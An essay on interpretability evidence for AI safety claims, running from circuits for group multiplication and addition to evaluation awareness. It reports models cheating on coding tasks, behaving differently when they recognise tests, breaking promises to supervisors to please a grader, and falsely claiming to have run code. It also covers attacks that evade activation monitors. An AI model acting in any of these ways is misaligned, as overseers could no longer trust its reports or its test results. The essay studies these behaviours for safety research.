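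Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it does something simpler. On their account, a neuron might check whether the two rearrangements together move an object from position 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement moves the object from position 1 to some position i, and the second moves an object from some position j to position 5. The check succeeds only if i and j are the same. The network gives the five positions values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracts the value of i from the value of j, and the result is 0 if they match. Twenty-five checks of this kind identify any rearrangement without multiplying matrices. (The rearrangements that pass a check form what mathematicians call a coset.)

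Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits this one. The trace from the 4 × 4 matrices is one less than the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position, so a network that counts matching positions will produce the scores that matrix multiplication predicts. Stander and colleagues also looked directly for the matrix lookup and the multiplication, and found them only in the single-entry case.

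The coset account, unlike the matrix account, predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value will improve the network without any retraining. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 when the positions match, but also when their difference is negative, so other neurons have to detect those mismatches. With the absolute value, every mismatch gives a positive number. Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

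Some of their other interventions were less informative because the coset and matrix accounts both predict the results. When they reversed the signs of both inputs to the neurons, accuracy stayed at 100%, and when they reversed the sign of only one, it fell to 0%. The matrix account predicts this because the product of two matrices stays the same if both change sign and changes sign if only one does.

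Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete. The matrices are present in the weights, but they act by shuffling a small set of vectors. For five objects, this set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one per object, and each matrix moves the vectors as its rearrangement moves the objects. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. A neuron stays at 0 if the combined rearrangement takes the second vector of its pair to the first. When active, it lowers the scores of answers that would take the second vector to the first. The network therefore uses the matrices to perform the check that Stander and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues also found that all the neurons in such a circuit take their values from one shared direction, which was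 missing from both earlier accounts.

McCracken and colleagues see a link with modular addition, where neurons in their networks respond to ranges of neighbouring numbers that work like approximate cosets. They conjecture that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets, but they trained networks only on modular addition.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced the method on networks that pick the largest of several numbers. The proof begins with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. A program then calculates the margin between its scores for the right answer and the best wrong one, and bounds how far the real network's scores can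 differ from the idealised ones.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer a score of 3. If every score in the real network is within 0.8 of its idealised value, the right answer scores at least 4.2 and every wrong answer at most 3.8, so the real network must be correct. If scores could differ by 1.2, a wrong answer might score higher, so the program doesn't count that pair of inputs as correct. The network's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of pairs the program counts.

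The explanation saves work because, in the idealised network, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements the network is given. The margin is therefore the same for every pair, and the program needs to compute it only once.

This method ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. When Wu and colleagues used only the earlier explanations, they could not obtain a useful guarantee faster than by trying every pair. This suggests that those explanations leave out something necessary for the proof, but it doesn't show that they are false, and someone else might find a better way to use them.

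A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If it describes a mechanism that the network doesn't have, the idealised network will usually differ too much from the real one and the guaranteed accuracy will be low, perhaps 0%. A high guarantee from a fast proof is therefore good evidence that the explanation captures real structure in the weights. But the guarantee is only about accuracy. A rival explanation might give an equally good guarantee, and the proof doesn't predict what would happen if an experimenter changed an activation.

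Failure is harder to interpret, because the 55% of networks without a high guarantee may work differently, or they may work as described but with too many small irregularities. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies these irregularities as a key obstacle. If a hundred parts could each be off by 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1, although in practice most of the errors would probably cancel. This difficulty is likely to grow with the size of the network. Even so, according to Wu and colleagues, Chun Hei Yip and others applied the method to another task in 2024, bounding the errors of networks that do modular addition.

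### Ordinary sums in language models

Language models learn to add from general text, and nobody can list all their possible inputs. Even small transformers trained only on addition can be complicated. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Quirke and Barez's finding that such transformers split a sum into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different digit positions.

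Researchers have proposed three accounts of addition in general language models:

| Proposed by | Account | How it would give 36 + 59 = 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, 2024 | A collection of heuristics | Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within some range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it |
| Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025 | Trigonometry | The model places 36 and 59 on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds the angles |
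| Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025 | Two parallel paths | One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and another finds that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5 |

The three explanations may be compatible. Suppose a model adds angles to compute a sum whose correct value is 95, but each resulting angle can be off by 10 degrees. On the circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so the sum could be anything from 93 to 97. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so the final digit must be 5. The period-100 circle then acts as the rough path and the period-10 circle as the last-digit path. A neuron that is active for only part of the period-10 circle would look like a heuristic for certain final digits, and removing it would harm some sums more than others, as Nikankin and colleagues' account also predicts.

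This is only a how-possibly reconciliation, and the evidence comes partly from different models. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. The attribution graph for Haiku also includes features that act like entries in an addition table, but the graph comes from a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of substitute that learned a spurious lookup table in Lange and colleagues' experiment.

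To find out whether the accounts conflict, researchers need cases in which they predict different results. For example, an experimenter could set the position of 36 on the small circle halfway between 6 and 7. If the model rotates angles smoothly, 5 and 6 should become about equally likely as the final digit of the sum. If it uses separate heuristics for numbers ending in 6 and in 7, there is no reason to expect this result. Failing to see it would be ambiguous, though, because ordinary text never puts the model in this state.

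The trigonometric account also doesn't settle whether the model uses a clock or a pizza, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. Ordinary inputs might be enough to tell which it uses. Both 43 + 44 and 36 + 51 equal 87. On the circle with period 10, 3 and 4 are neighbours but 6 and 1 are opposite, so a pizza would get almost no information from that circle about the second sum. The circle with period 5 would still work, but 82, 87 and 92 share the same point on it. A model that used pizzas should therefore be more likely to confuse 87 with 82 or 92 on 36 + 51 than on 43 + 44, while a model that used clocks should show no such difference.

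### A model's account of its own sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This school method would produce the right answer, so Haiku had given a how-possibly explanation of its own behaviour, but the attribution graph shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, and learned separately how to do them.

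The model's explanation is weak evidence of how it adds, because a model trained on human text would probably describe the school method however it actually did the sum. The graph is better evidence, but it omits part of the model's computation, so the absence of a carrying step doesn't prove that the model never carries.

To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter could replace Haiku's activity for the final digits 6 and 9 with its activity for 2 and 3, while holding the features for the rough size of the sum at their original values. Both pairs sum to a number ending in 5, but only 6 and 9 produce a carry. The answer should fall to 85 if Haiku carries, but stay at 95 if it combines a rough estimate with a final digit.

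## What evidence a safety claim about a mechanism needs

How a language model adds matters little to most users, as long as the sum is right. The reason a model refuses to help someone build a bomb matters more, because it affects whether the model will refuse next time. But some safety claims don't depend on the reason, so we need to know what a claim asserts before we judge the evidence for it.

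### Five kinds of safety claim

"This model is safe" can mean at least five things, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Is a how-possibly explanation enough? | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well on inputs like those tested | Yes, and so is no explanation | Good results on a large, independent sample of such inputs |
| A given mechanism contributes to the behaviour | No | Changing the mechanism in the original model changes the behaviour as predicted, and random changes of the same size don't |
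| That mechanism is the main cause | No | The same, and little of the behaviour remains without the mechanism when other components can't compensate |
| No harmful mechanism exists | No | A search finds nothing, and the same search finds most harmful mechanisms that researchers plant |
| The behaviour will hold in new conditions | No | A how-actually explanation, and evidence that the mechanism still operates, and nothing overrides it, in those conditions |

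A mechanism can contribute to nearly every refusal without being the main cause. For example, a unit that responds to words such as "explosive" might make refusals slightly more likely, while other parts of the network have most of the influence on whether the model refuses.

How-possibly explanations are more useful to a critic of a safety claim than to its defender. Suppose a developer argues that a model will behave well in use because it behaved well in testing. To challenge this argument, a critic only has to describe a plausible mechanism that would let a model pass the same tests and fail later. This is close to the use Dray had in mind, which was to show that something people had dismissed could happen. The developer then needs a test that a model with this mechanism would probably fail.

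### Refusing harm or recognising a test

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses all of them. It may refuse because it recognises harm. Or it may recognise that it is in a safety test, where refusing is the expected answer. ("Recognises" here means only that the activations carry the information and that the output depends on it.)

If each request independently has a probability p of getting a harmful answer, the probability of no failures in 3,000 requests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

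p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that receives a million such requests a day could still give up to about a thousand harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 requests consist of 100 requests, each reworded 30 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the developer has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3%.

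Even with independent tests, the limit applies only to requests like those in the sample. If every request in the sample looks like a test, a model that refuses only in tests will also get a perfect score, and it might comply with every request that looks real. Another 3,000 requests of the same kind would halve the limit to 0.05%, but would not help show which mechanism the model uses.

Some current models behave differently when a prompt mentions testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a coding task in which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the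 work very tentative, and the line may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

Now suppose that the developer, on other evidence, considers it four times as likely that the model recognises harm as that it recognises tests. The developer finds a direction in the activations that seems to signal a test, suppresses it, and sends more harmful requests. The model still refuses. Say that this result has a probability of 0.9 if the model recognises harm. If it recognises tests, the probability is 0.3, because the developer may have suppressed the wrong direction. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

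(4 / 1) × (0.9 / 0.3) = 12 / 1

which is a probability of about 92% that the model recognises harm. This is useful evidence, but it leaves a chance of 1 in 13 that the refusals depend on recognising a test. Being 99% confident takes odds of 99 to 1, so the developer would need two more independent results of the same strength, which would bring the odds to 108 to 1.

Repeating the experiment with new requests would not provide those results. If the developer has suppressed the wrong direction, a model that recognises tests will keep refusing however many requests it receives, so the probability of an unbroken run of refusals never falls below 0.3. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.3, and the odds can't exceed about 13 to 1. To raise the odds further, the developer needs a test that wouldn't fail for the same reason.

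The odds also ignore mechanisms that the developer hasn't listed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model merely reacts to certain words, in which case it would also keep refusing with a probability of 0.9. Dividing the other 90% in the ratio 4 to 1 gives these figures:

| Mechanism | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm | 72% | 82% |
| Recognises a test | 18% | 7% |
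| Reacts to certain words | 10% | 11% |

The odds between recognising harm and recognising a test are still 12 to 1, but the probability that the model recognises harm is 82% instead of 92%. The likelihoods are also rough judgements, so the result can't be near-certain. If the 0.3 should have been 0.6, the test would have raised the original odds only to 6 to 1.

### Separating motives with opposite beliefs

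In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test for a similar problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

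To separate them, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader. They train the model on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a fictional preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would be easier, but a model might disbelieve it or see that it was being tested. They give examples of models that recognized the test and then chose what they expected the evaluators to approve of.

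Teaching a model one new belief isn't enough to reveal its motive. Suppose the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) to for-loops, and then starts writing comprehensions. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. In early experiments, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference when it read that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must agree with the law.

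Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of the model on opposite conflicts. The table gives the share of programs that would use comprehensions in idealised cases:

| What the model follows | Copy 1: grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy 2: grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Copy 1 minus copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| The users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
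| Neither | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

They applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so the late checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities.

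Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can't complete its task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
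|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The copy in the right-hand column broke its promise far less often, even though the leadership there wants the task done. If the late checkpoint mainly followed its developers, that copy should have broken its promise more often. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader contribute to the checkpoint's behaviour in such tasks.

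The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also tests the method on models whose motives are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other evaluations, it put the grader slightly ahead of users even for the model trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues think this model had learned its role less well than the others. That is plausible, but it means the check was only partly successful. The method also gave the expected result for a version that Redwood Research had trained independently and that had learned to cheat on unit tests. That version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

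Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They draw conclusions about the original checkpoints from measurements of copies that had received further training, and they did not compare the two broadly on unrelated prompts. They also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked, so a failure to find a gap in a new model might be due to the documents. The test also doesn't show why the grader's approval matters to the model. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified, in which case it would have no reason to behave well once the grader lost its power over it.

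The same idea could distinguish the two explanations of refusal. A developer could train one copy of the model on documents that describe safety tests as always containing some harmless detail, such as a date in an unusual format, and another copy on documents that describe the detail as appearing only in real requests. If the model refuses because it recognises tests, adding the detail to a harmful request should make the first copy refuse more and the second refuse less. If it refuses because it recognises harm, the detail should make little difference to either copy.

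### When the analyst's choices change the explanation

That test depends only on behaviour. If a developer also wants to support a safety claim by identifying the components responsible, it matters whether another analyst would identify the same ones. The EU's AI Act gives this question legal weight because it requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of "the general logic of the AI system". *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, tests whether a circuit is stable enough to support such a filing.

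The experiment uses GPT-2 small and the "Mary and John" task. It varies seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to search for the circuit, what to replace removed activations with and how to score the result. Every option comes from a published implementation. A fixed program then converts each circuit into a short statement about which layers are mainly responsible and how many components are involved. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

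Two randomly picked combinations of these seven choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Both are supposed to describe the same model doing the same task. Holding the scoring method constant, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Even among circuits of equal size, and with statements that mentioned only the layers, the disagreement was still 27.1%.

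The headline figure probably exaggerates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end of the range was 51%, about chance for choosing between the two names. Few analysts would submit an explanation based on such a circuit. The largest circuits, with 5,000 connections or more, were much more accurate and all led to the same statement, but they probably include so many components that hardly any other statement was possible. Among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs still disagreed. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task. It does suggest that the circuits contain some information, because random circuits of equal size disagreed 42% of the time, compared with 27% for the real ones.

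*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes that an explanation is fit to file only if a large enough share of defensible analyses lead to the same statement. Even at the most lenient threshold it considers, 80%, the GPT-2 explanations fail by a wide margin. This rule would screen out fragile explanations, but an explanation could pass without being how-actually, because all the analyses could share an error, for example if the accepted methods all replaced activations with zeros.

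### How one developer uses internal evidence

Developers already cite evidence from inside their models in system cards, the test reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an analysis with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into an English description. An AI investigator used these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote.

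In one conversation, the model could not run code, but it rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the second version "wins decisively". At those words, the autoencoder produced descriptions such as "never actually ran it in the session". In other conversations, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. It then behaved well in some cases, but in others it took the conversation for a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway.

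Anthropic modestly concludes that these patterns resemble those in earlier models and don't indicate significant misalignment, and the evidence couldn't support much more. The analysis covered conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The findings therefore can't show how common the patterns are, or whether the released model has them. They also come only from reading activations, which can't establish that the model used the information to produce its output.

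In the same card, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the evidence behind the change was behavioural.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes a stronger claim from internal evidence. According to Anthropic, when the model takes reckless actions for a user, it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Anthropic also had evidence from interventions for a related claim about graders. Højmark and colleagues report that steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This supports the claim that the representation contributes to the behaviour.

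For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured how often recognising a test seemed to affect what the model did. An AI judge scored each conversation in an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the recognition to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 had such scores in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

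This is the information a reader of the audit most needs. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and we can't tell from the 43% by how much. Anthropic itself advises on its Alignment Science blog that how much an audit finding should change one's view of the risk depends partly on whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit.

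### Does a safety claim need the mechanism?

Anthropic had estimated the effect for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing alignment tests was 0%, but rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising an evaluation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses this case to argue for a more practical approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chooses proxy tasks with measurable results, close enough to a real safety goal that success on them would be a sign of progress towards it. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better on Sonnet than more complex methods did.

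The team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved their reconstruction of activations, but could not tell how much each improvement mattered. It learned more by testing a prediction. If the features described the network well, classifiers built on them should have performed better on new kinds of input, but for the most part they didn't.

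Joshi and colleagues see the same failure as support for their view that researchers need to establish which causal structure their evidence identifies. In their view, nobody should have expected the classifiers to generalise, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new inputs. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out mechanisms that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They accept that steering and probing can be useful without such an analysis, but argue that in safety-critical uses people have to ask why a method works and when it will stop working.

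Joshi and colleagues think that how much detail researchers must identify depends on the task. To steer a model, they may only need to identify a group of directions that together carry a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. Joshi and colleagues also concede that guarantees at the top of the causal ladder are exceptionally hard to obtain.

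The pragmatic approach seems right for finding faults. The Sonnet result undermined the reassuring 0%, and researchers didn't need to know exactly what the subtracted direction represents to show this. They only needed to rule out that the steering itself created the misbehaviour, which they can check by subtracting random directions of the same size. But a developer who wanted to report 8% as the model's real rate of misbehaviour would need to know much more. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so the real rate might be higher, and it may have altered other things that affect the rate. Reassuring claims about a model therefore need the kind of analysis that Joshi and colleagues call for.

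Some readers of the DeepMind post objected to giving up the larger ambition. One argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around a practical benefit. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that partial methods can still reduce risk substantially. Nanda doubts that the larger ambition is feasible. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

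### Can a search show that a mechanism is absent?

Without such understanding, a claim that a model contains no harmful mechanism must rest on searches that found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the searches were to find such a mechanism if one existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful mechanism, and that a search never gives a false alarm. If the search would find 80% of such mechanisms, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If it would find only 30%, the chance falls only to 0.07/0.97, or about 7%.

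Researchers can estimate these detection rates with planted mechanisms, but the rate may be much lower for mechanisms of other kinds.

Detection is harder still when somebody is trying to avoid it. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues tested several kinds of monitor that check a model's activations for signs of harmful output. They searched for inputs that would make the model give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of these attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then retrained a monitor on all the earlier attacks more than 70 times, and each time they found a new attack that evaded it.

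These attacks show that a model can produce the same kind of harmful output with many different patterns of activation. Failing to find one of those patterns is therefore weak evidence that the output can't occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. The attacks were deliberate, however, so they don't show that ordinary training hides harmful mechanisms.

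Compact proofs can guarantee a minimum accuracy over all listed inputs without a search, but so far they work only for small networks. For a large language model, a developer can defend a narrower claim, such as that a search found 45 of 50 planted mechanisms of certain kinds and no others. Shortening this to "no harmful mechanisms" would be misleading, because the search missed five of the planted mechanisms and was tested only on those kinds.

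### A reporting standard

A safety claim about a mechanism is much easier to assess if the developer reports five things:

- **Claim.** Which of the five kinds of claim it is, and for which version of the model.
- **Rivals considered.** The other mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour, including any that the developer couldn't rule out.
- **Discriminating test.** What each rival predicted, what happened, and which result would have counted against the claim.
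- **Range of inputs.** Where the test inputs came from, and how they differ from those the model will receive in use.
- **Unexplained remainder.** How much of the behaviour persists without the mechanism, how far other defensible analyses disagree, and what nobody has tested.

Here is how the entries might look for the imagined refusal study and for Højmark and colleagues' experiment on honesty:

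| Entry | Refusal | Honesty in a late o3 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Recognising harm contributes to refusal | Beliefs about the grader contribute to whether the model keeps a promise |
| Rivals considered | Recognising a test; reacting to certain words | Following the developers; responding equally to any authority |
| Discriminating test | Suppress the signal for a test; the model still refuses, which is three times as likely if it recognises harm as if it recognises a test | Give two copies opposite beliefs; they break the promise 87% and 9% of the time |
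| Range of inputs | Requests like the 3,000 in the sample | Two honesty tasks, for one training run without safety training |
| Unexplained remainder | A chance of at least 1 in 13 that the model only recognises tests or does something else | Why the model seeks approval; which components are involved; side effects of the extra training |

Outside reviewers could check such entries. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula already compares system cards for transparency and verifiability, as in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

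The entries would also help the developer choose what to test next. In the refusal study, the developer could run the experiment with the harmless detail that supposedly marks a test. If the detail made no difference, and that result was ten times as likely for a model that recognises harm as for one that recognises tests, the odds in favour of harm recognition would rise from 12:1 to 120:1. The result wouldn't rule out a model that only reacts to certain words, because such a model would ignore the detail too. To test that possibility, the developer would need harmful requests that avoid the usual words and harmless ones that contain them.
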